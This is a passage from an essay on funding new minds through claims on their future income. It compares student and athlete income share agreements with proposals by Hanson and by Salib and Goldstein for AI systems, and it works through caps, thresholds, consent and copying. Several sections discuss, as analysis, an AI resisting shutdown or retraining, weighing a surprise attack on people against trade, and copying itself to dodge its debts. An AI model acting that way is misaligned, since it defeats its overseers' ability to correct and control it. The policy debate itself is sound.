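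One of Hanson's two better arguments is that newborns already owe something, because governments expect them to help repay the national debt. He put the American debt at about $100,000 per citizen in bonds alone, and much more with promised pensions and health care. In a later discussion on Overcoming Bias, he complained that critics accept this but call it slavery when a child owes any debt to a parent. The comparison shows that people tolerate some obligations from birth. But citizens get roads and schools in return, can vote on the terms, and usually pay no income tax if they earn nothing, and no creditor can claim the national debt from a particular citizen.

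The other argument is that parents already choose a child's country, school, language and religion, all of which limit what the child can do later. Hanson asked for a clear principle that allows those choices but forbids parents to choose a debt. A reader suggested that society doesn't let parents enforce their choices with violence, and that collecting the debt would ultimately require it. Hanson's critics can probably defend the narrower claim that an adult can leave the religion or country their parents chose, but a court would make them keep paying the debt.

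Claims on children's income have a precedent. According to Tertilt and Schoonbroodt (2016), parents in Western societies before the 19th century had legal control over their children far into adulthood, which gave them access to much of what the children earned. This history suggests that a right to someone's income may be hard to separate from power over their life.

### Can predicted approval replace consent?

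Hanson writes that betting markets could ensure that children approve of most of these deals. But the bets are on whether a child will be glad to exist, and people can be glad to exist while resenting what they owe. The market can therefore screen out terrible lives but does little to prevent bad deals. Suppose it predicts a 2 percent chance that a child will regret existing if the parents take a tenth of the child's income, and a 6 percent chance if they take four tenths. If both deals are allowed, the parents have an incentive to ask for the larger share.

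Each person can also consent only for themselves. If a hundred births each carry an 8 percent risk of regret, about eight of those people will wish they had never existed, and they will still owe the money. The government could release anyone who expressed regret, but then every debtor would gain by expressing it. Hanson wonders in passing whether suicide should be the proof of regret. That would discourage false claims, but anyone who regretted existing and went on living would then count as satisfied in the market.

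A maker who can design a mind to be grateful can also design it to be content with almost any terms. The predicted chance of regret would then be close to zero, whatever the mind owed. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expects lenders to look for minds with the most "extreme and pliable values", since these are the most likely to repay. A mind's predicted approval is therefore useful evidence only if whoever benefits from that approval didn't choose the mind's values. Human parents also influence their children's values, but much less reliably.

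The idea works best for copies of adults. In his 2009 post, Hanson wrote that copies would be adults from the start and should be very good at estimating each other's preferences. The copied lawyer would also remember agreeing to the loan. She could wake up as the original, who keeps her house and job, or as the copy, who owes the money. If she settles the terms before she knows which, she has a strong reason to make the debt bearable. In the short story *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a mind publishes the conditions on which strangers may copy it. The strangers can't impose an unreasonable debt, and each copy must have a reasonable chance of paying off what it owes or else go free. The conditions also forbid torture and guarantee contact with the outside world.

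This is much closer to real consent than a bet on a baby's future opinions. But by Hanson's account of the market, makers would prefer to copy minds that asked for less, and a few such minds would be enough to fill most jobs. Someone who set LoadBear's conditions might rarely be copied unless the law required similar terms for everyone.

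## Goldstein and Salib's proposal to pay AI developers from their systems' earnings

Hanson would let makers set the terms on which new creatures exist. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, would instead start by giving advanced AI systems the legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. A system with those rights could sell its own work and keep the money, so its developer would need another way to recover the cost of building it. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving the developer a share of the system's earnings.

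### Why give AI systems rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that these rights would make people safer. Their argument concerns systems about as capable as people, with goals somewhat different from their developers'. The law now treats AI as property, so a developer can switch off or retrain a system that pursues the wrong goals. A capable system that expects this has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to strike first. Trade gives both sides something to lose. If a system can sell people a vaccine for computing power and rely on keeping what it receives, both sides may gain more from years of such deals than from a fight. The argument depends only on how the systems behave, not on whether they are conscious.

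Salib and Goldstein add an economic argument in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, their short version of another paper. Workers owned by someone else have little reason to work hard or invent things, and they can't move to the jobs where they would be most useful. Salib and Goldstein therefore expect an economy with free AI systems to grow faster. They accept that the systems would use resources that people could otherwise have had. In their example, AI systems end up consuming half of everything, and people are better off once the economy is more than twice as large as it would have been.

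That could take a long time. If rights raised growth from 3 to 4 percent a year, the economy would take about 72 years to become twice as large as it would have been without them. If the systems paid 15 percent of their half to human investors, people would break even after about 57 years, although the investors would get the money first.

### Who would pay to build one

Salib discussed the developer's problem with Daniel Filan in a 2025 interview on episode 44 of the podcast AXRP. Filan compared giving AI systems rights to requiring every developer to publish its AI models for anyone to use. Such a requirement would slow AI development in practice, even though it sounds favourable to AI, because few companies would spend heavily on a model they had to give away. Rights for AI systems might also slow development.

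Under Goldstein and Salib's proposal, a developer could not direct all of a system's time or turn it off at will. Salib called this radical from the companies' point of view. If Congress granted AI systems these rights and gave developers nothing in return, he expected companies to stop building such systems or move to another country. They might also build systems that don't pursue their own goals.

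The Windfall Trust article says in one sentence that developers could still be paid, "possibly" with a share of their creations' earnings, but gives no rate or cap. In the interview, Salib suggested that a system might owe its creator 15 or 20 percent of its revenue until the investors had made 100 times their investment. He named no income threshold or time limit, and he presented the figures as an illustration because he and Goldstein had not yet settled many of the details.

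### What a hundredfold return means

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a system and takes 15 percent of its revenue. The share ends when the developer has received $100 billion, so the system must first bring in about $667 billion:

$100 billion ÷ 0.15 ≈ $667 billion

At 20 percent, it must bring in $500 billion. The next table shows how long the 15 percent share would last for systems with steady revenue. For comparison, it includes a cap of 2.5 times the investment, the cap Purdue first set for its students.

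| Yearly revenue | Yearly payment | Developer recovers $1 billion | Share ends with a 2.5-fold cap | Share ends with a hundredfold cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $75 million | After 13 years | After 33 years | After 1,333 years |
| $5 billion | $750 million | After 16 months | After 3 years and 4 months | After 133 years |
| $50 billion | $7.5 billion | After 7 weeks | After 4 months | After 13 years |

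A fast-growing system would reach the hundredfold cap sooner. If its annual revenue started at $500 million and grew by 30 percent a year, it would reach the cap in year 23, when its revenue would be about $160 billion.

For most systems, though, the cap would make almost no difference to either the investor or the system. For an investor who wants a 10 percent return, a permanent claim on 15 percent of the revenue of the system that brings in $5 billion a year is worth $7.5 billion today. The payments that the cap rules out, from year 134 onwards, account for only about $23,000 of that.

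No ordinary student would reach a hundredfold cap either. A Purdue student who received $10,000 and paid 15 percent of a $60,000 salary each year would need 111 years to pay $1 million, a hundred times the original amount. Even Fernando Tatis Jr., whose first big contract obliged him to pay Big League Advance 17 times what it gave him, would be far below the cap.

A high cap can be reasonable if most investments fail, as they do with baseball players. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on each of ten systems and only one succeeds. To earn 10 percent a year with repayment after ten years, the developer needs about $26 billion from the successful system. On the same assumptions, the developer needs the full hundredfold return only if about 1 system in 39 succeeds. Investors in an unproven technology might face such odds. Once developers know how to build systems that sell, a much lower cap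 would still compensate them for the risk.

### Revenue is not income

Most student contracts protect low earners mainly through an income threshold, which Salib's sketch doesn't include. The lack of a threshold matters more for an AI system than for a student because the system would pay a share of its revenue, from which it also has to buy computing power.

Suppose a system earns $1 billion a year and spends $900 million on computing. It has $100 million left, but it owes its developer 15 percent of its earnings, or $150 million. It can't pay that for long, even though its work is worth more than it costs to run. If it spent $800 million on computing, it could pay, but the developer would take three quarters of what remained.

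Hanson's stock avoids this problem because its holders can claim only the income left after certain expenses. But the system could exaggerate its expenses, which are harder to check than revenue. A threshold based on the ordinary cost of running a system of that size would be a workable compromise.

A system could also owe unpaid amounts for a very long time. While discussing who should pay for damage done by AI systems, Salib remarked that the law does not have to let any entity declare bankruptcy, and that a system could pay a court judgment out of its future earnings. If earnings shares were treated the same way, a system that fell behind could not clear its debt through bankruptcy.

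### Would an AI have agreed?

Salib thinks the arrangement might be a good deal for the AI too. He appeals to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment made famous by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. Salib says that an AI behind the veil would prefer a world in which it exists and has to repay the cost of its creation.

As he puts it, this is a defence of repaying the developer's cost. A developer who spends $1 billion and wants a 10 percent annual return needs $2.6 billion after ten years. Justifying $100 billion requires a separate argument, and the only good one is that successful systems must cover the cost of failed ones.

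The comparison also leaves out other possible terms. Suppose developers could build 100 systems. With a tenfold cap they build 70, and each keeps earnings worth 90 units to it. With a hundredfold cap they build all 100, and each keeps 70 units. If the chooser might be any of the 100, including one that nobody builds, it expects 63 units under the lower cap and 70 under the higher one, so it chooses the higher. A chooser that knows it will exist prefers the lower cap.

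Salib's defence therefore assumes that systems nobody builds have missed out on something. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt needed a similar assumption about unborn children. The assumption is contested, and even if it is right, it favours the hundredfold cap only when that cap leads developers to build many more systems. If developers built 80 systems under the lower cap, the first chooser would expect 72 units and would choose the lower cap as well.

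Another of Salib's remarks weakens the defence. Filan suggested requiring each AI system to buy liability insurance from its own developer. Salib objected that a developer with no competitors could charge far too much, because a system that needed the insurance to be free would pay an "astronomical" price. The developer also has no competitors in offering the system its existence. A system that valued existing might accept a 15 percent share or a 90 percent one, so its acceptance is poor evidence that the terms are fair.

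A legal limit on the share would stop developers from exploiting this. But lawmakers would have to base the limit on what developers need to recover their costs, rather than on what a system would agree to.

### The share as a tax on trade

Filan also pointed out that a share of revenue works like a tax on everything the system sells. Suppose a hospital will pay $100 for an analysis that costs the system $90 in computing power. Without the share, both can gain from a deal. With a 15 percent share, the system would keep only $85 of the $100 and lose $5. It would have to charge about $106 to break even, which is more than the hospital will pay, so the sale doesn't happen.

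Lost deals are especially worrying for Salib and Goldstein because their case for safety depends on trade. They argue that people could still do useful work for systems that are better than them at everything. A system might hire people to maintain its servers so that it can save its computing power for more valuable jobs. But Filan thinks the gains from such deals could become so small that even a modest extra cost would end them.

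Goldstein and Salib's model of conflict gives a rough idea of how the developer's share would affect the system's incentive to trade rather than attack. A successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 points to the attacker, and each round of peaceful trade is worth 3 points to each side, so trade becomes the better choice after 1,667 rounds. If the developer's share cut the system's gain from 3 points to 2.55, it would take 1,961 rounds.

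In the model those extra rounds make no difference, because both sides expect to trade indefinitely and value distant gains as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that if the two sides valued later gains less, trade would generally need more rounds. That is true only if the discount is small. If the value of each round falls by more than 0.06 percent from the one before, the gains from trade never add up to 5,000 points. With the developer's share, the limit falls to 0.051 percent. The share therefore changes the outcome only in the narrow range between these limits, where it removes the system's reason to keep the peace. Salib acknowledged this to Filan, saying that a tax would prevent some trade and could lead to conflict if cooperation was barely worth it to begin with.

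Filan himself suggested an answer to this: a capped share eventually ends, and the tax then falls to zero. Salib added that a system could spread the cost over all the deals it expected to make. This is a good argument for a cap, but a cap set at a hundredfold return doesn't help much. The system that brings in $5 billion a year would pay the tax for 133 years under that cap, compared with less than four years under a 2.5-fold cap.

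Even a low cap would put new systems at a disadvantage. A system that had finished paying could do the hospital's analysis for anything above $90, while a newer one would need $106. Developers would find it harder to recover the cost of new systems, at least for routine work where older systems could compete.

### What happened to OpenAI's cap

Salib took the hundredfold figure from OpenAI and argued that its limit on returns didn't seem to have put anybody off investing. OpenAI had limited investors to 100 times their money since 2019, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. It removed the cap in a restructuring completed in October 2025.

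At least one large investor cared about OpenAI's structure. SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if the company had not restructured, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. The restructuring also changed how easily OpenAI could sell shares to the public, among other things, so the cap may not have been SoftBank's main concern. Still, Salib's example is weaker now than when he gave it.

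Under the old structure, profits above the cap were meant for OpenAI's nonprofit. The restructuring gave the nonprofit a stake in the company instead. Bret Taylor (2025), announcing the change for OpenAI in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the stake at about $130 billion and said the nonprofit would get more if the company reached a certain valuation. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, a comparison by campaigners against the restructuring, puts the stake at 26 percent and notes that the nonprofit has no claim to profits above a cap. The publication Obsolete called this an enormous loss because the old caps might eventually have brought the nonprofit trillions of dollars.

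In Salib's version, the AI system takes the nonprofit's place and keeps whatever it earns after the investors reach the cap. The system would need stronger protection than the nonprofit had. If the cap were a contract term, the system could refuse to change it, provided that courts enforced its contracts. But a legislature could raise a cap set by statute, just as the British government made student loans more expensive by freezing the repayment threshold.

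Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should be able to vote. They recognise that a government could tax systems so heavily that their rights meant little, but note that few governments treat foreign companies or non-citizens that way, because doing so would destroy the gains from trade. This incentive gives systems some protection against losing an extreme share of their earnings, but much less against a gradual increase from 15 to 20 percent, which would leave most of the trade in place.

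### Systems that choose to repay

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes giving AI systems property rights without requiring them to share their earnings with their developers. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He argues that a company would have to train systems that want to repay what they cost. In *48*, a later episode of AXRP, he told Filan (2026) that Anthropic could probably quite easily train a version of its model Claude to hand over most or all of its wages.

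Assadi's main argument for rights is that systems that owned property would be reluctant to rob or kill people, because doing so would undermine the property rights they relied on. He adds that rights would give companies a stronger commercial incentive to build cooperative systems. A company that owns a dangerous system gets all the profit from it, but other people would bear much of the harm from a revolt, so the company has too little reason to prevent one. If the system owned its wages and could refuse to share them, a company that failed to give it cooperative goals would lose money.

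A compulsory share weakens this incentive, because the developer gets its 15 percent from any productive system, whatever the system's goals. Assadi notes that Goldstein and Salib treat the match between human and AI goals as fixed, whereas he expects rights to improve it. As a partial remedy, Salib suggested to Filan that a developer could be liable for harm done by a system it had trained negligently, which would give the developer a financial reason to take care.

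Filan objected that a developer who can make a system voluntarily give up its wages can probably make it do anything else, so giving the system rights would achieve little. Assadi replied that the goals of later systems may drift from those of the first ones, and that people will need stable property rights by then. He added that if giving systems cooperative goals proves hard, companies will stop building them because they can't expect repayment. The proposal would then work as a pause on AI development, which he regards as an advantage.

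Assadi and Filan also considered treating the cost of training as a signing bonus. Assadi thought this would not justify the expense. As he understood it, training a model costs about as much as running it over its whole life, and no employer pays half of someone's total compensation upfront. As a compromise, he suggested giving the developer a stake of less than 100 percent in the system's earnings, which is close to Salib's proposal. Filan found a compulsory share of perhaps 10 percent more convincing than voluntary repayment.

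Voluntary repayment, the method Hanson called gratitude, may not be kinder to the system than repayment enforced by a court, because it has no natural limit. A system trained to give away all its wages would pay far more than one that owed 15 percent, and it might go on paying long after the developer had recovered its costs.

A developer could also use both methods, collecting its legal share and training the system to donate the rest. The cap would then not limit how much the developer received. To prevent this, the law would have to count such gifts towards the cap and forbid the developer from accepting any more once the system had reached it.

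## How the student cases and the digital cases compare

The proposals for funding new minds take most of their terms from contracts that students and athletes have signed. This table compares the main cases. Hanson's and Salib's ideas are only sketches, so some terms are missing.

| Case | Who agrees | If they refuse | Income threshold | Payment cap | Length | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
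| Friedman's 1955 plan | The student | Other work, or other funding | Typical earnings without the training | None | Working life | The government |
| Yale | The student, with a parent or sponsor | Other funding, or another college | None | 150% of the loan, plus interest | Up to 35 years | Yale |
| Australian loans | The student | Pay upfront, or don't enrol | A$69,528 | The balance | Until repaid or death | The government, which can change them later |
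| English Plan 5 loans | The student | Pay upfront, or don't enrol | £25,000 | The balance | 40 years | The government, which can change them later |
| Purdue | The student | Usually a loan to a parent | $20,000 | 2.5 times the funding, later 2.3 | 80 to 116 months | Purdue |
| BloomTech | The student | Pay upfront, or don't enrol | $50,000, in a related job | $30,000 | 24 monthly payments, within five years | The school |
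| Big League Advance | The player | Minor league pay | Nothing due until he reaches a top league | None | 25 years | The firm sets the price, the player the percentage |
| Hanson's creature, funded by stock | Nobody on its side | It never exists | Certain expenses | Not stated | Not stated | The maker |
| Hanson's child | The parents | The child may never exist | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The parents and investors, if a betting market approves |
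| Salib's sketch for AI systems | Nobody on its side | It never exists | Not stated | 100 times the investment | Not stated | Not settled |

The payment terms have much in common. Salib's 15 or 20 percent is within the limit that the 2026 American bill would set for students, and lawmakers could easily add Purdue's threshold and cap. The cases differ more in who agrees to the contract and what happens if they refuse. Every student and player in the table could turn the contract down and go on with their life, though some had poor alternatives, while the creature, the child and the AI system have no say.

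### Whether a mind owes its maker for existing

Schwitzgebel and Garza use "existential debt" for the idea that a created being owes its life to its maker, who may therefore end or subjugate it as long as its existence has been worthwhile overall. The idea is most plausible for farm animals. A steer grazes happily for some years, and the rancher would never have raised it without planning to kill it for meat. Since the steer's life depended on that plan and was good on the whole, it supposedly has nothing to resent.

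Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether this argument works for steers, but they reject it for a machine with a human-level mind. In their example, a couple kills their nine-year-old son to afford a boat. The couple could argue that they would never have had him if they had known they must support him until he was 18, and that his years with them were happy. It is monstrous to conclude that the killing was acceptable, so the reasoning must be faulty. A condition doesn't become fair just because the maker would not have created anyone without it.

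This undermines a common defence of creation debts, that the mind would not exist without them. A creator might still justify taking a share of the mind's income by the size of the share and the cost it covers, but can't justify it just by pointing out that the mind would otherwise not exist.

Schwitzgebel and Garza place the main obligation on the creator and consider three models for the creator's relationship with an AI: parent and child, employer and employee, and god and creature. They think the employment model is usually too weak, though it could suit an AI that can already support itself and joins willingly. A student's investor has even fewer duties than an employer. The investor didn't make the student and doesn't have to help if she fails, which is tolerable because she has other people to turn to, while a new mind may have only its creator.

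In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001), the philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that procreators have a responsibility "to make fair provisions for their progeny", and that there is a moral reason not to set up something today that will harm a being who comes into existence tomorrow. The second principle covers a contract drafted before the mind exists, so the mind's creator can't escape blame by arguing that there was nobody to wrong at the time.

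Fair provision doesn't obviously rule out repayment. Suppose a mind costs $20,000 to make and $5,000 a year to run. Its creator gives it $10,000, enough to cover two years of running costs, and takes 10 percent of its income above $20,000 a year until the creator has recovered the full $30,000. A mind that never earns more than $20,000 a year pays nothing and keeps the $10,000. One that earns $60,000 a year pays $4,000 a year for seven and a half years. A creator who provides nothing and takes a share of the mind's income from the first dollar would be much harder to defend on Bostrom's principle.

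Bostrom adds that creators share responsibility for what their creations do, to the extent that they control what they make. Student funders have no such liability. Purdue, for example, would not have to pay if a graduate it had funded caused a car crash. A creator who shares in a mind's earnings should probably also share the cost of its mistakes, at least when they result from its design.

### Benefits that nobody asked for

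The philosopher Seana Shiffrin gives a more general reason to worry about burdens that come with being created. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), she imagines a rich man who wants to give gold to the people of an island but cannot ask them first, so he drops cubes of it from a plane. Most people are unhurt and become rich, but a cube breaks one man's arm. Although the injured man may be better off overall, Shiffrin still thinks the donor wronged him and owes him something for the injury.

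Shiffrin compares this with a rescuer who breaks an unconscious person's arm while saving them from something worse. The rescuer needs no permission because the injury prevents a greater harm, whereas the gold only adds a benefit. Creating someone is more like dropping the gold, since people who are never created don't suffer from not existing. She doesn't conclude that having children is always wrong, but she thinks it is morally riskier than people assume, and that parents may owe their children compensation for the burdens they impose.

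A creation debt is in one way worse than the broken arm, because the creator imposes it on purpose and profits from it, while the donor did not want to hurt anybody and would have avoided it if he could. It is as if the donor had billed the islanders for the gold. The creator can reply that it would not have created the mind without the prospect of repayment. This is a fair point about incentives, and it supports a debt that covers the cost of creation, but it does little to support a larger one.

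### Consent that someone else imagines

The usual defence is that the mind would have agreed if someone could have asked it. Salib's veil of ignorance and Hanson's regret market are both ways to estimate whether it would have agreed.

People often rely on imagined consent in emergencies, as a surgeon does with an unconscious patient. Shiffrin gives four reasons why it is weaker in the case of creation:

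- Nobody suffers a great harm if the creator does nothing.
- The harms that follow from creation can be severe.
- The new person can't escape their situation without a high cost.
- The guess about consent isn't based on anything about that particular person.

Good contract terms can reduce some of these problems. A threshold and a cap limit the harm the debt can do, and an easy exit would let the mind escape the debt without giving up its life. The last problem is smaller for Hanson's copied lawyer, whose preferences are known because the original can state them. No contract can change the fact that a mind doesn't need rescuing before it exists.

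A creator could instead make the mind first and then ask for its agreement. Schwitzgebel and Garza note that an AI, unlike a baby, might be capable of mature judgment from the start, so it could consider an offer on its first day. If it would keep running whether or not it accepted, its agreement would be as real as a student's.

A student signs an income share agreement before the course begins, but a digital mind can agree to one only after it has been created. By then it gains nothing by agreeing to repay the cost of its creation, so a selfish mind would refuse. If creation cost $20,000 per mind and 30 percent refused, the rest would have to pay about $28,600 each to cover the total, and more would refuse at that price. The creator could offer something new in exchange, such as further training or better hardware, and add part of the creation cost to the price. That would work only if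 the mind couldn't buy the same thing for less elsewhere.

It is therefore difficult to get a digital mind's real consent and also recover the full cost of creating it, unless the mind is grateful or an earlier version of it agreed. This is probably the most important difference from student finance, where students consent to the funding and commit to repaying it by signing the same contract.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) says that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. An income share agreement seems to meet this condition, because it requires no payments from someone with no income. But a graduate who stops work can often rely on family or public benefits, while a digital mind without income may lose the computer it runs on. The mind is free to refuse work only if someone guarantees its running costs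 for a while.

### Why almost 92 percent could look like a bargain

The most that a funder can charge depends on what the other side can do instead. Suppose a student would earn $40,000 without training and $60,000 with it. If she looks only at the money, she will reject any share above a third, because she would be left with less than $40,000:

highest share = ($60,000 − $40,000) ÷ $60,000 = 1/3

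Now take a digital mind that also earns $60,000 and needs $5,000 a year to run. Its alternative is never to exist. If it prefers a bare living to that, its maker could charge almost 92 percent:

highest share = ($60,000 − $5,000) ÷ $60,000 ≈ 91.7 percent

The limits vary even more if the student can borrow. The following table assumes that she needs $20,000 and can choose between a ten-year loan at 7 percent and a ten-year income share.

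| Who is choosing | The alternative | Highest share worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Student who can borrow | Train and repay $2,848 a year | 4.7% |
| Student who can't borrow | Earn $40,000 untrained | 33.3% |
| Mind that costs $5,000 a year to run | Never exist | 91.7% |
| Mind that costs $500 a year to run | Never exist | 99.2% |

All four earn $60,000 a year. The student who can borrow gets the best terms because lenders compete for her. If the maker of a $20,000 mind took 91.7 percent of its income, it would recover its money in less than five months, so the price would not be based on the cost of making the mind.

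The last row may be the more realistic one for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect the hardware for such a mind to become much cheaper than supporting a human body. If the maker can take everything above running costs, it can also take the savings from cheaper hardware, which would ordinarily benefit the worker.

A creator should get its costs and a reasonable return, however much the mind values being alive. The analogy is to *Post v. Jones*, the whaling case, in which the Supreme Court gave the rescuers a reward instead of the bargain they had struck. A defender of the 92 percent share might say that the mind still gets a better bargain than the student. The student who pays a third gives up her whole gain from training, while the mind keeps its life, which may be worth far more to it than any salary. But the same reasoning would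 let a rescuer charge a drowning man everything he owns.

The opposing argument, that the creator should get all the returns, is about incentives. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers a creator whose autonomous AI might discover valuable intellectual property. If the creator won't receive the returns, it will invest less in developing the AI. A partial share might be enough to get the AI built, but the paper argues that the social benefits of full investment outweigh any gain from dividing the property.

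That conclusion depends on the paper's assumption that Orphan and its creator are about equally able to exploit a discovery, so that who owns the discovery has little effect on output. Salib and Goldstein disagree, because they expect free workers to be more productive. Their Windfall Trust article cites Markevich and Zhuravskaya's finding that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18 percent. At a 92 percent share, a mind keeps only $8 of each extra $100 it earns, which is closer to a serf's position than to a Purdue graduate's.

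The Russian evidence applies only to minds that have their own aims and could use money to pursue them. If a creator can make a mind that works just as hard without pay, taking a high share of its income barely reduces output. This removes the economic objection to a high share, but the moral objection is at least as strong.

### Who knows more, and who chose the preferences

Herbst and Hendren found that students usually know more about their own prospects than an investor does. In baseball, though, the investor may know more than the player.

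A creator could know even more, because it may have tested the mind's design, watched earlier copies work and recorded what each earned. The mind would know little about its prospects beyond what its creator told it. It might read a contract much better than a student does and immediately understand how a cap or a default clause works, but that skill is of limited use if someone set the terms before the mind existed.

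Creators can also influence how the mind feels about those terms. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry especially about the temptation to build human-level AI that wants to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. A student may sign a bad contract because she is young or short of money, but the investor didn't shape her preferences to make her like it.

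Bostrom and Shulman point out that consent can fail even when nobody designs minds to be compliant. An unusually compliant mind could copy itself to meet demand, and the copies could form what they call an "enormous exploited underclass". Suppose a company offers 1,000 different minds a contract that takes 60 percent of their income, and ten accept. The company then makes 10,000 copies of the most agreeable one. Every worker has willingly accepted the contract, although 99 percent of the minds first offered it turned it down.

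Exact copies also let a creator test the sales pitch. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on copies could reveal a mind's psychological weaknesses, and that an attack perfected on one copy would work on the rest. A creator could present the same contract in 500 different ways, each to a fresh copy of the same mind, and keep the version that the mind accepts. Colleges also choose their words carefully, as Purdue did, but each student hears the offer only a few times and remembers it.

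Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motives, but they want creators to avoid making minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist. This check is useful because it covers how the life goes as well as what the mind says about it. They also suggest that earlier saved versions of a mind could approve or veto later changes to it. The same procedure could test a contract. If a version saved before the creator adjusted the mind's preferences rejects the terms, the later version's acceptance shouldn't count for much.

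### One debt and many copies

Unlike a student, a digital mind might not remain a single individual for as long as it owes money. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and brings in AI systems from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the systems involved no longer exist, and it is unclear how many separate AI agents there were.

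A funder trying to find out who owes it money would face the same difficulty as someone trying to determine who should be liable for harm. Digital minds can also avoid payment by copying themselves. If nothing is due on earnings below $30,000, a mind that earns $60,000 could divide its work among three copies that each run a third of the time and earn $20,000, so that none of them would owe anything. It could also shut itself down and leave its skills to a new copy with no debt.

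Copying can hurt the minds too. Suppose each generation pays for the next in exchange for a claim on 10 percent of the new generation's income, and each new copy also inherits the older claims. How much the copies keep depends on whether each claim applies to their whole income or only to what is left after the other claims.

| Generation | Keeps, if each claim applies to what is left | Keeps, if each claim applies to the whole income |
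|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | about 59% | 50% |
| 10 | about 35% | Nothing |
| 20 | about 12% | Impossible to pay |

No single parent in this family takes more than a tenth of the mind's income, so a legal limit on each contract would be useless. The limit has to cover the combined claims on one mind, as the 2026 American bill would do for students.

The creator's return also depends on whether copying a mind copies the creator's claim on it. Suppose a mind costs $20,000 to make and owes at most $50,000. After ten doublings, there are 1,024 copies. If each copy owes up to the full $50,000, the creator can collect up to $51.2 million on a $20,000 investment, even if the copies paid for their own hardware. If the copies share the original cap, the creator can collect at most $50,000, or about $49 per copy.

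Dividing the claim among the copies is much fairer, because the creator paid only once. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AIs might share rights and responsibilities in a similar way, for example over intellectual property or reputation. Copies might even find such sharing natural. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention the philosopher Grau's suggestion that minds made to be duplicated might have a less vivid sense of where one self ends and another begins.

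Most of the cost of an AI system will likely come from training the first copy. If training costs $1 billion and the company sells a million copies, each copy's share is $1,000. A mind that earns $60,000 a year and pays 10 percent of its income would repay that in two months. It would reach a cap of 2.5 times its share in five months, and Salib's cap of 100 times in almost 17 years.

But the company can't be sure of selling a million copies. If it sells only 10,000, each copy's part of the cost is $100,000, and the same 10 percent share takes almost 17 years to recover it. A workable rule would start with a cautious estimate of sales and lower every copy's cap as more copies sold. This is a kind of pool, like Yale's, except that new members reduce what the others owe. Each mind should still have its own cap, to avoid Yale's mistake of making members pay for others who default.

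The one good reason for a claim to follow the copies is that a trained mind could sell duplicates of itself for little more than the price of the hardware, leaving buyers no reason to pay the company that spent the $1 billion. Bostrom and Shulman accept that the law might have to restrict such sales to preserve the incentive to invest in training. Student contracts never needed such a restriction because a graduate can't duplicate her degree. A shared claim that ends once the company has recovered its costs and a reasonable return would protect the investment without giving the company permanent control over whether a mind may copy itself.

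Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity, the A-corp, that could also help. It would hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. AI systems would run it, and each of its official actions would need a secure digital certificate. If the A-corp owed the creation debt, making more copies of a mind inside it wouldn't multiply the debt, and shutting down a copy wouldn't cancel it. The systems in charge would have a reason to guard the A-corp's money because they would need it to pay for computing power. But an A-corp would have human owners, so the law would still have to specify how much of its earnings belonged to the minds that did the work.

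### Long lives and short careers

Most student contracts end well before retirement. For a digital mind, the same number of years could be a tiny part of its life or more than its whole career.

Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine an artificial twin who can expect to live another thousand years. A claim on income with no end date would be far more serious for her than for Friedman's graduates, who would eventually retire. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than people. A mind that ran a thousand times faster would experience 10,000 years during a ten-year contract. Even if the percentage were no higher, the mind might feel that it had owed money forever. Capping total payments in dollars avoids having to choose whether to measure the contract in the mind's subjective time or in calendar time.

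Early obsolescence seems a more immediate danger. A company can replace an old mind at once with a fully trained new one, and Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could cause minds to be erased very frequently, when they are no longer the best use of their hardware. These minds would be psychologically mature but young in years, and could live much longer. A mind with savings could pay for its own computer after it lost its job.

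Suppose a digital mind earns $60,000 a year for three years, then nothing. It spends only the $5,000 a year it needs to run, and earns no interest on its savings.

| Creator's share | Savings after three years | How long the savings keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $147,000 | about 29 years |
| 50% | $75,000 | 15 years |
| 90% | $3,000 | about 7 months |

A student who paid 50 percent of her income for three years would be poorer but would probably recover. For a digital mind with a short career, the share determines how long it survives. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds that die young when they could have lived for a long time could have an especially strong claim to resources or other compensation. That is a reason to protect the savings of a mind with a short career, even if its income is high for a year or two.

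Creators will want the opposite. If a mind will earn for only three years, its creator has only that long to recover the cost and will ask for a larger share. A $20,000 cost is easy to recover, since 12 percent of a $60,000 annual income comes to $21,600 over three years. If the mind cost $150,000, the creator would need more than 80 percent. Perhaps creators shouldn't make a mind whose earnings can't cover both the cost of making it and a decent retirement.

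Savings also matter to Assadi's argument that property rights would make AI systems safer. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, his interview on AXRP, he says that weaker systems would oppose taking property from people who no longer do useful work, because those systems will become obsolete too and will want to keep what they have. A system that has handed over nearly all its earnings has little to keep, so it has less reason to defend anybody's property.

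### Which protections could carry over

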